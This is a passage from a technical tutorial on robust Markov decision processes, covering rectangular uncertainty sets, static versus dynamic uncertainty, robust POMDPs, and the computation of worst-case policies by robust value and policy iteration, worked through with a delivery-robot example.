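In U₁ nature can choose each probability without regard to the others. Such a set is called (s,a)-rectangular because it is the Cartesian product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, just as a rectangle combines every horizontal coordinate in one interval with every vertical coordinate in another. In U₂ the value of x determines y, but both belong to s₀, and z remains free. This makes U₂ s-rectangular, a product of one set per state. Actions in the same state may share an unknown, but different states may not. In U₃ the value of x also determines a probability at another state, so the set is non-rectangular.

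Grand-Clément tests whether a set is s-rectangular by combining two of its models into a third, which uses the first model's probabilities at some states and the second's at the rest. An s-rectangular set always contains this third model. U₃ contains (x, y, z) = (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) but not the combination (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), so it is not s-rectangular. Using state-action pairs instead of states gives the test for (s,a)-rectangularity. An interval MDP always passes this test because each action has its own bounds.

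### Which policies suffice

The kind of set determines what kind of policy the planner needs. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed this for discounted reward in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), assuming that nature fixes the probabilities once. The last column below covers a smaller task, finding the worst case for a given policy. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

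| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Finding a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s,a)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | Polynomial time |
| Convex, s-rectangular | Stationary, randomized | Polynomial time |
| Convex, non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomized | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, (s,a)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, s-rectangular | History-dependent, randomized | NP-hard |
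| Nonconvex, non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomized | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Interval MDPs belong in the first row, so their planner can ignore the past, choose actions without randomizing, and use a slightly modified form of value iteration.

Nonconvex rectangular sets are difficult because minimizing even a linear function over an arbitrary nonconvex set can be hard. For convex non-rectangular sets, the difficulty comes from the links between states. Grand-Clément shows this with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof turns each of the n vertices of an arbitrary directed graph into a state, with no actions to choose. The reward is 1 at the starting state and 0 elsewhere, so nature minimizes the total by postponing each return to the start. Nature may use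 only the graph's edges, and the probabilities of entering any state must sum to one, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. Under these constraints, the average time until the next return is at most n steps. The discounted total therefore can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and nature reaches this minimum exactly when the graph has a cycle that passes through every vertex once. Deciding whether such a Hamiltonian cycle exists is NP-hard. Without the constraint on entering probabilities, nature could treat each state separately and the problem would be easy.

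### Why the Bellman equation needs rectangularity

The Bellman equation gives each state one value and optimizes each state separately, which fails when states share an unknown. In an example simplified from Grand-Clément's notes, a probability p between 0 and 1 affects two states. The first state gives an average reward of 1 − p. In the second, the planner can take a reward of 0 or accept a bet with an average reward of 2p − 1. A planner who is certain to start in the second state should decline the bet because its worst-case average is −1.

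Now suppose the two starting states are equally likely. A planner who always declines the bet gets (1 − p)/2, which is 0 in the worst case. A planner who accepts it half the time gets exactly 1/4 whatever p is, because the bet does well when the first state pays badly. The best action in the second state therefore depends on how likely the process was to start in the first, which a value computed for the second state alone cannot reflect.

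*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, outside special cases, s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones that let a planner solve the problem through a fixed-point equation like Bellman's. Some non-rectangular sets work in particular cases, but according to the paper they give no truly different assessment of how well a policy performs.

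*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the obstacle differently, saying that non-rectangular sets have no contractive Bellman operators. An operator is contractive if it brings any two guesses closer together, which guarantees convergence. This description is a little misleading. Grand-Clément proves that the robust update is contractive for any compact set, rectangular or not, so it always converges, but without rectangularity its limit need not be the robust value. The update considers one state at a time and ignores links between states, so in effect it solves the problem for a larger set without those links. Value iteration on a non-rectangular model will therefore return a number with no warning that it may not be the robust value.

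### Whether nature sees the action first

With an s-rectangular set, the value also depends on whether nature sees the planner's latest action before it chooses, and papers often don't state which they assume. Suilen and colleagues give a two-action example whose figures correspond to two end states, worth 50 and 100. Action a leads to the state worth 50 with probability x and to the state worth 100 with probability 1 − x, while action b does the reverse. The unknown x lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

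If nature sees the action, it chooses x = 0.9 after a and x = 0.1 after b. The planner then ends in the poor state with probability 0.9 after either action, so the value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, the planner can toss a fair coin between a and b. Each end state then has probability 0.5 whatever x is, so the value is 75.

The planner needs the coin because nature knows the policy. A planner who always chose a would face x = 0.9 and get only 55, even if nature could not see the action itself. Convex s-rectangular sets may therefore require randomized policies. If nature can see each action, it can also ignore the link between a and b, and the planner gets 55, as if the two actions had separate intervals.

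Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem assume that nature does not see the latest action when the set is s-rectangular. This assumption is natural when the unknown is physical, since the slipperiness of a floor doesn't depend on which action a randomized policy happens to pick. It makes no difference in an interval MDP, because nature can choose a separate distribution for each action in advance.

### Choosing once or at every visit

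Under static uncertainty, each unknown probability keeps one value throughout, while under dynamic uncertainty it may take a new value each time the system visits a state. Iyengar introduced these terms, and Nilim and El Ghaoui independently called the two cases time-stationary and time-varying. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a delivery drone. A dented blade gives the drone an unknown but fixed chance of drifting off course, whereas wind changes that chance during the flight.

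The difference can matter only if the system uses the same probabilities more than once. The robot does so if it always chooses "long", because it returns from D to J with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25 and then has to pass through D again. Its chance of reaching G after exactly one such return is the probability of going to J on the first pass times the probability of reaching G on the second. A dynamic nature can minimize this product by setting the probability of J to 0.15 on the first pass and that of G to 0.65 on the second, which gives 0.0975. A static nature must use one distribution for both passes. If J has probability 0.15, then G has at least 0.73, because X can have at most 0.12, and the product is at least 0.1095. No other permitted distribution gives a smaller product.

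But the robot only has to reach G eventually, and for that objective the two rules give the same value. Let W be the lowest chance of success from D that a dynamic nature can bring about. Whenever the robot comes back to D, nature faces the same problem as before, so

W = min over p in U(D, proceed) of [ p(G) + p(J) · W ].

The minimum is again at 0.65 for G, 0.23 for J and 0.12 for X, so W is still 0.844. The same distribution is worst on every pass, so allowing nature to change it between passes does not change W.

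The general proof for (s,a)-rectangular sets and discounted reward uses the same idea. When the planner's policy is fixed and stationary, nature faces an MDP of its own, as Grand-Clément explains. This MDP has the same states, its actions are the distributions in the uncertainty set, and nature's aim is the lowest total reward. In an MDP some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, so nature has a best reply that assigns one distribution to each state and action and never changes it. Rectangularity ensures that these separately chosen distributions form a single model in the set. A static nature could have picked that model at the start, so a dynamic nature can't push the policy's value any lower.

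Under static uncertainty, a planner with memory might gradually learn the fixed probabilities, but this cannot improve its worst-case guarantee. Choosing the distribution that is worst for the robust values at every state and action gives one MDP in the set, and the robust values satisfy its ordinary Bellman equation. Even a planner who knew from the start that this was the true model could therefore do no better than the robust values, with or without memory. In the robot's case, 35 percent of corridor trips in this model lead to X and 60 percent lead straight to G, while D has the distribution given above. "Long" is the best choice in this model, with a success chance of 0.844.

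Both steps rely on the planner having a stationary optimal policy, and some objectives have none. Lecture slides on the PRISM website give the example of reaching a goal in exactly two steps. One plan uses the same action twice. It succeeds if the first use has one result, with probability p, and the second has the other result, with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A static nature can lower the probability of success, p(1 − p), only to 0.24, but a dynamic nature can lower it to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Another plan succeeds with probability 0.2 in both cases, so the optimal plan depends on whether nature is static or dynamic. For such objectives, the usual algorithms compute the dynamic value. According to the slides, dynamic uncertainty is often unrealistic, depending on the time scale, but the value it gives is a safe lower bound when the true probabilities are fixed.

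### One cause behind several intervals

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a tiled hall and then climb a dusty ramp. Let w be the unknown wetness of the floor, from 0 for dry to 1 for soaked. Water makes the tiles slippery but settles the dust, so the robot crosses the hall with probability 0.95 − 0.15w and climbs the ramp with probability 0.80 + 0.15w. Taken by itself, each probability can be anything in [0.80, 0.95].

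An interval MDP with these two intervals allows both probabilities to be 0.80, which would require the floor to be soaked and dry at the same time. The robust value of the route is then 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. If both stretches share a single w, the worst case is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which occurs at either extreme of wetness.

The lower figure is still a correct bound. The intervals contain every model that some value of w can produce, and adding impossible models to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it. If the delivery needs at least a 0.60 chance of success, the interval model is enough to approve the route. But it can mislead a planner that compares routes. Given a second route with a guaranteed 0.70 chance of success, a planner using the interval model would choose that one, although the route through the hall and ramp is better for every possible w.

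The loss occurs because the two stretches are at their worst under opposite conditions. If water also made the ramp slippery, so that both probabilities were 0.95 − 0.15w, a soaked floor would be the worst case for both. The shared-cause model would then also give 0.64, and assuming independence would lose nothing. A modeller who suspects a common cause should therefore check whether it pushes the important transitions in opposite directions.

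Schnitzer and colleagues use such links to tighten the intervals before planning, but this would not help in the hall-and-ramp example, because each endpoint is possible by itself. If the robot can observe the floor, the modeller can make wetness part of the state. Otherwise, the modeller faces a trade-off that *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* describes. Weaker independence assumptions make the robust value less conservative but the problem harder to solve.

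### A short list of candidate models

Sometimes the planner has a few complete models and knows that one of them is right. A multi-environment MDP represents this case as a finite set of MDPs that share their states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. One of these MDPs is chosen at the start and stays in effect. In an interval MDP, the probabilities at one state can vary independently of those at another, but here the probabilities at one state generally determine those at all the others. Remembering the past is therefore worthwhile, because what happens at one state is evidence about the probabilities at the others.

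In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, the planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives none. The system then returns to the start. The two candidate models differ in which action leads to the good state. With a stationary policy, the planner can do no better than toss a fair coin at every visit to the start, which yields an expected discounted reward of about 4.87 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. With a policy that uses memory, the planner tosses the coin once, sees which state follows, and chooses the good action from then on. This yields about 9.27, close to the 9.74 available to a planner who knew the right model from the beginning.

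This advantage depends on nature having only two options. Suppose the first action leads to the good state with some probability p between 0 and 1, and the second with probability 1 − p. Nature can then set p to one half, which makes the actions equally good and leaves nothing useful to learn, so no policy can guarantee more than 4.87. If the modeller gives each action its own interval [0, 1], nature can send both to the bad state, and the value is 0. An interval model can therefore discard nearly everything a planner knows when that knowledge concerns how the probabilities are related.

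With discounting, a planner with memory can eventually stop learning. Grand-Clément shows that for any tolerated loss, some policy within that loss of the optimum becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. The smaller the tolerated loss, the longer this can take.

One can also treat a multi-environment MDP as a partially observable MDP whose hidden component, the identity of the environment, never changes. Existing methods for partially observable MDPs then apply, and some questions become easier because the hidden component is fixed. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether some single policy reaches a goal with probability one in every environment is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory. For partially observable MDPs in general, the corresponding question is EXPTIME-complete and needs exponential time in the worst case.

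### When the planner cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner receives observations that may not reveal the state. A robot with a poor camera, for instance, might be unable to tell J from D. A robust POMDP adds uncertainty sets for the transition probabilities. Its planner would usually need memory even if the probabilities were known, because earlier observations carry information about the current state.

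The argument that static and dynamic uncertainty agree relies on a stationary policy, under which nature faces the same situation every time the system enters a given state. The argument can fail when the planner's next action depends on earlier observations, because two visits to the same state can then have different worst distributions, and a dynamic nature can use the history to choose between them. Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ even for an (s,a)-rectangular set and a finite number of steps. In their example, the robust value is 66⅔ under static uncertainty and 65½ under dynamic uncertainty.

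There are also cases in between. Bovy and colleagues use the term "stickiness" for the rule that determines when a choice by nature becomes permanent. In one of their scenarios, a town installs monitors to detect drones in no-fly zones. It first tries different positions, so the probability of detection varies, and then leaves the monitors in place, which fixes the probability. The order of moves also matters. In a non-rectangular model with fully visible states, the value is 150 if nature moves first and 30 if it sees the planner's action, a much larger gap than the one between 75 and 55.

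To make the rules explicit, Bovy and colleagues translate each robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, which involves chance and doesn't require either player to see the full state. Each state of the game records the state of the original system and the probabilities nature has already committed to. Different rules for nature lead to different games, which is why the values can differ. For a finite number of steps, they prove that the game has an equilibrium, so an optimal value exists and max-min equals min-max. They leave the case of infinitely many discounted steps open.

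The same work classifies six earlier papers on robust POMDPs. Four use dynamic uncertainty and let nature see the action, and two use static uncertainty with nature moving first. One of the four defines its problem with a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the dynamic version. Comparing results from this literature therefore requires checking which game each algorithm solves.

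Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, extend the connection to logical requirements, such as reaching a goal, always avoiding a hazard or visiting a place again and again. They assume dynamic uncertainty and (s,a)-rectangular sets that are polytopes. In their game, nature responds to each action by choosing a corner of the polytope, which has six corners for the robot's "short". By choosing among the corners at random, nature can produce any distribution in the set. They also translate games back into robust POMDPs, so hardness results carry over as well as algorithms. Both translations take polynomial time if the input lists the corners. But a set defined by intervals can have exponentially many corners, so these results do not imply equally fast algorithms for a model given only by its bounds.

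In the resulting classification, a problem's difficulty depends heavily on who can see the state. With full observation, deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability is in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. If the planner can't see the state, the question is undecidable even for ordinary POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. Deciding whether a policy can reach the goal with probability one is EXPTIME-complete if only the planner has a limited view, and it remains open if nature's view is limited too.

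Practical methods therefore limit how much memory a policy can use. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) represents a policy as a finite-state controller, whose memory consists of a fixed number of nodes. The method computes a controller for one POMDP in the set, finds a POMDP in the set on which that controller performs badly, and repeats with the new POMDP. A neural network produces the controllers, which may not be optimal, but the method can calculate each one's worst-case cost exactly under dynamic uncertainty.

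## Computing a worst-case policy by value iteration

A planner who can see the state of an interval MDP needs neither memory nor a finite-state controller. Robust value iteration, a small modification of ordinary value iteration, finds the robust value and a policy that attains it.

### The robust Bellman update

Suppose the planner is in state s with k + 1 moves left. Let Vₖ(s′) be the largest discounted return it can guarantee from s′ with k moves left. The planner takes action a, nature picks a distribution p from U(s, a), and the system moves to some next state s′. Because the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the choice of p doesn't restrict what nature may do later. Nature can therefore arrange the worst future for each s′ separately, which leaves the planner with Vₖ(s′) there, and then choose p to make the average as low as possible. The guaranteed value of the action is

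Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vₖ(s′) ],

and the planner takes the best action:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Qₖ₊₁(s, a).

The minimum over p is the only difference from the ordinary Bellman update.

Iyengar proves that this recursion gives the right value even if the planner may remember the past and choose at random. Randomizing doesn't help because each action has its own minimum, so a planner who tosses a coin between two actions gets a weighted average of their Q values, which can't exceed the larger one. Remembering the past doesn't help either, as working backwards from the end shows. With no moves left, the value depends only on the final state, so the value with one move left depends only on the state before it, and so on back to the start.

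When the objective is to maximize the probability of reaching a goal, the update has no rewards or discounting, and the goal's value stays at 1. Vₖ(s) is then the highest probability the planner can guarantee of reaching the goal from s within k moves.

If a reward is also uncertain, with its own interval, nature picks the lower end. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) also allows an action's reward to be linked to its transition probabilities, in which case nature must choose both together.

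### Finding the worst distribution

The inner problem is to find the minimizing p for one state and action. Number the possible next states 1 to n, and let wᵢ be the bracketed quantity for next state i, its reward plus its discounted value. Nature wants to minimize Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, subject to lᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ uᵢ and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1. This is a linear program, but a greedy procedure solves it directly:

1. Sort the next states from the lowest w to the highest.
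2. Give each one its lower bound. The probability still to be assigned is B = 1 − Σᵢ lᵢ.
3. Go through the sorted list and raise each probability to its upper bound for as long as B lasts.
4. When B no longer covers a full increase, give that next state whatever is left and leave the rest at their lower bounds.

For the robot at D, the lower bounds add up to 0.88, so B is 0.12:

| Next state | Value | Lower bound | Room below upper bound | Added | Result |
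|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| J | between 0 and 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| G | 1 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.65 |

For "short", the lower bounds leave 0.36 of the probability to assign. Adding 0.33 to X raises it to 0.35, adding the remaining 0.03 to D raises it to 0.05, and G stays at 0.60.

An exchange argument proves that the greedy procedure is correct. Suppose that in some distribution q in the set, a next state i is below its upper bound while a better one, j, is above its lower bound. Moving probability m > 0 from j to i, with m at most uᵢ − qᵢ and at most qⱼ − lⱼ, gives a distribution that still satisfies every bound and sums to one. The average falls by m(wⱼ − wᵢ), so q was not the minimum. A minimizing distribution exists because the set is closed and bounded, and in it, if any next state is below its upper bound, every better one must be at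 its lower bound. When all the values differ, only one distribution in the set has this property, and the greedy procedure builds it. When some values are equal, there may be several, but they differ only in how they divide probability among equally good next states, which doesn't change the average.

Sorting takes O(n log n) operations and the pass through the list takes O(n), so the update takes O(n log n) in total, compared with O(n) for an ordinary update. A general linear-programming method would be far slower. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives its running time as O(n³·⁵L), where L is the number of bits needed to write down the problem.

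If rewards don't depend on the next state, w has the same order as V, and one sort of all the states works for every action in that update. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that if we knew how the states rank by value, we could pick the worst MDP in the set and solve it. Because we don't know the ranking, the algorithm ranks the states by their current estimated values, picks the MDP that is worst for that ranking, performs one ordinary update on it, and ranks the states again. If rewards do depend on the next state, sorting by V alone can give the wrong distribution, because a next state with a low value may come with an immediate reward large enough that moving elsewhere would be worse.

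The greedy procedure looks sequential, since each next state gets what the earlier ones have left over. But the result has a closed form. After sorting,

pᵢ = lᵢ + min( uᵢ − lᵢ, max(0, B − Rᵢ) ),

where Rᵢ is the total room, the sum of uⱼ − lⱼ, over all next states j before i in the order. A computer can calculate such running sums in parallel and then find all the probabilities at once. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, used this to run robust value iteration on graphics processors. They compared their package with two existing programs on 35 models from the literature, asking each for the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps. On the largest model, PRISM took 1,235 seconds, while the new package took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics card.

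For the optimistic value, nature maximizes the average, so the states are sorted from best to worst. The rest of the procedure is the same. At D, the probability of G rises to 0.75, J gets the remaining 0.02 and ends at 0.17, and X stays at 0.08.

### The robot's robust policy

Start with V(G) = 1 and zero everywhere else. The table shows the guaranteed value of each action at J, and the values of J and D after each update:

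| Update | "Short" at J | "Long" at J | V(J) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0.6000 | 0.6500 |
| 2 | 0.6325 | 0.6500 | 0.6500 | 0.7880 |
| 3 | 0.6394 | 0.7880 | 0.7880 | 0.7995 |
| Limit | 0.6422 | 0.8442 | 0.8442 | 0.8442 |

In the second update, for instance, "short" is worth 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.6325, and "long" is worth 0.65, the value of V(D) from the first update. The new value of D is 0.65 + 0.23 × 0.60 = 0.788.

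The best action at J changes from "short" to "long" at the second update. A robot with only one move left can't reach G by the detour, so "short" is its only chance. With two moves left, it can go to D and then to G, with a guaranteed probability of 0.65. Extra moves help "long" much more than "short", because a robot that returns from D to J can try the detour again, while most failures in the corridor are permanent.

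The limit is 0.65/0.77, the worst-case value already found for always choosing "long". After the switch, every two updates multiply the remaining error by 0.23, and after ten updates V(J) is within 0.001 of the limit.

The policy from the first few updates can be wrong in other models too. In the six-cell grid from the lecture slides on the PRISM website, the intervals extend 0.01 or 0.04 to either side of the estimates. Robust value iteration on this grid picks south as the first move for two updates and then switches to east. The guaranteed value rises from 0.39 to 0.436, then to 0.4504, and eventually to 0.46.

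In the limit row, the 0.6422 for "short" is the guaranteed value of entering the corridor once and choosing "long" on any later visit to J. Always choosing "short" has a slightly lower guaranteed value. Its values satisfy V(J) = 0.60 + 0.05 V(D) and V(D) = 0.65 + 0.23 V(J), which give V(J) = 0.6325/0.9885, or about 0.640.

The optimistic calculation gives "short" the probabilities 0.95 for G, 0.03 for D and 0.02 for X. Together with the optimistic distribution at D, this makes V(J) = 0.9725/0.9949, or about 0.977. Always choosing "long" yields 0.75/0.83, or about 0.904. The full comparison is:

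| Policy | Worst case | Nominal | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "short" | 0.640 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| Always "long" | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.904 |

A planner who chooses "long" gives up 0.069 if the point estimates are exactly right and gains 0.204 in the worst case. Both policies have their worst values in the same model, so the gain is the difference between them under the same transition probabilities. If the nominal model and this worst model were the only possibilities, "long" would have the higher average chance of success whenever the worst model had a probability above about 0.25. The intervals don't specify that probability, so a planner who thinks the worst model very unlikely could reasonably prefer "short".

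The robust value of J is 0.844 and its optimistic value is 0.977. As Dean and colleagues explain, these values bound the best achievable value in every MDP in the set, which here is the highest probability of reaching G that a planner could achieve if it knew the true transition probabilities. Without this knowledge, the robust policy still guarantees a probability of at least 0.844, while the optimistic policy, "short", may succeed with a probability as low as 0.640.

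### Convergence with discounted rewards

With a discount factor below 1, robust value iteration converges from any starting values. Write T for the robust update, let V and W be two guesses at the values, and let d be the largest difference between them at any state. For any action and any distribution p, the average of r + γV is at most the average of r + γW plus γd, because the probabilities sum to one. Taking the minimum over p on both sides preserves this inequality, and so does taking the maximum over actions. Hence TV is at most TW + γd at every state. The same argument with V and W exchanged gives the opposite inequality, so

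max over s of |TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|.

This makes T a contraction with exactly one fixed point V\*, the robust value, and each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The optimistic update, which takes a maximum over p instead of a minimum, satisfies the same inequality.

How fast value iteration converges depends heavily on γ. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the initial values are zero, the initial error is at most 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95, this bound is 20, and 149 updates are enough to bring the error below 0.01. For γ = 0.99, the same guarantee takes 917 updates. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for ordinary discounted MDPs also need more computation as 1/(1 − γ) grows.

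In practice one stops when the values have nearly stopped changing. If c is the largest change in the last update, the remaining error e satisfies

e ≤ γc/(1 − γ).

The error before the last update was at most c + e. The update multiplied it by at most γ, so e ≤ γ(c + e), and solving for e gives the bound. With γ = 0.95, the error can be up to 19 times the last change, so stopping when the values change by less than 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.19. Iyengar's version of the algorithm takes a tolerance η and stops when the change falls below (1 − γ)η/(4γ), which makes the error at most η/4.

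The bound can be loose. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on arriving at G, with γ = 0.95. The robust values are 0.779 for J and 0.820 for D. After six updates from zero, the last change is about 0.005 and the bound gives 0.096, but the actual error is 0.006. The bound is loose here because it allows for a process that goes on forever, while the robot soon ends up in G or X.

The starting values affect whether stopping early gives a valid bound. If rewards are non-negative and the values start at zero, the robust values only rise towards V\*, so each intermediate value is a valid guarantee. The policy that takes the best action for the current values also achieves at least those values. Optimistic values that start at zero also rise towards their limit, so before they converge they may be too low to serve as upper bounds. Adding the error bound gives a valid upper bound, as does starting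 from a value that is certainly too high, such as the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

A planner gets a stationary deterministic policy from the limit V\* by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in TV\*. The policy's worst-case values satisfy the robust Bellman equation restricted to the chosen actions. V\* also satisfies this equation and is its only solution by the contraction argument, so the policy guarantees V\*. Memory and randomization can't raise this guarantee, as the comparison of static and dynamic uncertainty showed. With a deadline, the best action may depend on the number of moves left, as it did for the robot. The package by Mathiesen and colleagues therefore returns an action for every state and time step when there is a deadline, and one action per state otherwise.

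The policy that is best for the approximate final values loses at most 2γc/(1 − γ), twice the bound on the error in those values. If the policy's actions are only close to the best ones, a safe tolerance has to include a factor of 1 − γ. Iyengar's report allows any action within η/2 of the maximum and says that the resulting policy is within η of optimal, but a loss of η/2 at every step can add up to η/(2(1 − γ)), which is 10η for γ = 0.95.

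Without discounting, a small change in the last iteration does not bound the remaining error. Haddad and Monmege address this problem for interval models in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, and Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) address it for more general uncertainty sets in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

### The inner problem for L1 balls

An L1 ball needs a different inner algorithm because it limits the total movement of probability instead of each probability separately. Suilen and colleagues give one that starts from the estimate p̂. Nature adds ε/2 to the probability of the worst next state, or less if that probability would exceed 1. It then removes the same total amount from the other next states, starting with the best and moving to the next best whenever one reaches zero. Moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the budget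 ε whichever states are involved, so the most damaging move is always from the best remaining next state to the worst.

Suppose an action has four possible next states with values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, each with an estimated probability of 0.25. The estimated value is 0.50. With intervals of half-width 0.10, the worst-case distribution is (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), and the value falls to 0.32. An L1 ball of radius 0.40 also lets a total probability of 0.20 shift between states, but all of it can shift from the last state to the first. The worst-case distribution is then (0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05), and the value falls to 0.30.

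Zhong and Ye define the L1 ball over all states in the model, so nature may move probability ε/2 to the worst of them, even if the action can't lead there. For the robot, even a small ball around "long" would then allow a direct move from J to X. A modeller who knows which transitions are possible should let nature move probability only to those next states. An interval model does this when impossible transitions have an upper bound of zero.

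In a weighted L1 ball, changing some probabilities uses up more of the budget than changing others by the same amount. Nature may then do more harm by moving probability to a slightly less bad next state with a smaller weight than by moving it to the worst one. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, developed methods that still compute the robust update in quasi-linear time, meaning linear apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the new algorithms were many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a linear-programming solver.

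A box that allows the same error in every probability is an L∞ ball. For this case, Asadi and colleagues describe an algorithm that also starts from the estimate, with one pointer at the worst next state and one at the best. It moves probability from the better state to the worse one until either reaches its bound, then advances that state's pointer to the next state in the order. It stops when the pointers meet. The greedy procedure gives the same value because an L∞ ball is a special interval model. The two-pointer method also works for unequal intervals that contain the estimate. In the robot's corridor, it moves 0.30 from G to X, which puts G at its lower bound and X at its upper bound. D keeps its estimated probability of 0.05, so the result is again 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

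### Two errors in the inner step

A common mistake is to take the worst endpoint of each interval separately and forget that the probabilities must sum to one. When all values are non-negative, the worst endpoints are the lower bounds. At D these are 0.65 for G, 0.15 for J and 0.08 for X, so 12 percent of the probability is missing, and the calculation treats it as if it led to a state worth nothing. The guaranteed value of "long" then becomes 0.65/0.85 = 0.765 instead of 0.844. This is still a valid lower bound, because dropping a constraint can only lower the minimum, but it could make a planner reject a good policy. The same mistake is easier to notice in the optimistic calculation, where using all the upper bounds gives a success probability of 1.05 for always choosing "short".

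Dividing the lower bounds by their sum doesn't fix the mistake. At D it gives about 0.739 for G, 0.170 for J and 0.091 for X. This is a valid distribution within the intervals, but it isn't the worst one, and the value it gives "long", 0.890, is too high to be a guarantee. Adding 1 to every next state's value w tests whether the probabilities sum to one, because only then does the result of the inner problem rise by exactly 1. Rescaled lower bounds pass this test, so it's also worth comparing the program's answers with those of a linear-programming solver on a few small cases.

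The other common mistake is to sort the next states once and reuse that order after their values have changed. In the robot's first update, X and D both have value 0, so a program may put either first. If it puts D first, nature's distribution for "short" is 0.60 for G, 0.30 for X and 0.10 for D. Either order gives "short" a value of 0.60 in this update. But D's value then rises, and a program that keeps the old order still gives D probability 0.10. In the second update it computes a value of 0.665 for "short" instead of the correct 0.6325, and so wrongly chooses it over "long", which is worth 0.650.

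In this example "long" is still the better choice from the third update on. But a program that evaluated the policy "always short" with the old order would report a guarantee of 0.681, when the true worst case is 0.640. Any error from an outdated order makes the reported value too high, because the distribution it produces is still in the uncertainty set and its average therefore can't be below the minimum.

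## Policy iteration, linear programs and the cost of exact solutions

Robust value iteration can get as close to the robust value as the planner likes, but usually doesn't reach it exactly. Robust policy iteration, which Iyengar also described, improves a policy directly instead of a list of values. A finite model has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and each round produces a better one until no better policy exists, so the method ends with the exact robust value and a policy that attains it. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for discounted rewards and (s,a)-rectangular sets.

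### Evaluate, then improve

The algorithm repeats two steps, starting from any stationary deterministic policy:

1. Evaluate the policy by computing its worst-case value in every state.
2. Use these values to compute the guaranteed value of every action, and switch to the best action in each state.

Policy iteration stops when no switch would raise a value. Suppose again that the robot gets a reward of 1 on arriving at G, with γ = 0.95, and that its initial policy is "always short". The worst-case values of this policy are 0.637 at J and 0.789 at D. "Long" is then worth 0.95 × 0.789 = 0.750 at J, so the robot switches to it. The new policy has worst-case values of 0.779 at J and 0.820 at D. "Short" would now be worth only 0.639 at J, so the algorithm stops. It finds the exact values with one switch, whereas six updates of value iteration left an error of 0.006.

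The evaluation step is also an optimization problem, because it must find nature's most harmful reply. Once the policy is fixed, only nature has choices left, and the model becomes a robust Markov chain. Policy iteration can solve this problem too. It picks a distribution for every state, solves a system of linear equations for the resulting values, uses the greedy procedure to find the worst distributions for those values, and repeats until the values stop falling. For "always short", the point estimates give values of 0.942 at J and 0.879 at D. The greedy procedure then gives the worst-case distributions already found for the corridor and the detour. Solving the equations again gives 0.637 at J and 0.789 at D, and another pass changes nothing.

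### When to prefer it to value iteration

A round of policy iteration takes more computation than an update of value iteration. Solving the linear equations for S states by elimination takes about S³ operations, and nature's loop may repeat this several times per round. Value iteration avoids the equations, but the number of updates it needs grows with 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the guarantee computed earlier required 917 updates. Policy iteration is therefore most attractive when γ is close to 1 and the model is small enough for the equations to be manageable.

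It is also the better choice when the planner needs exact values. An error of 0.01 hardly matters if the true value is 10, but it makes the answer useless if the true value is 0.001. Asadi and colleagues point out that with value iteration it is easy to guarantee a small absolute error but harder to guarantee a high fraction of the optimal value.

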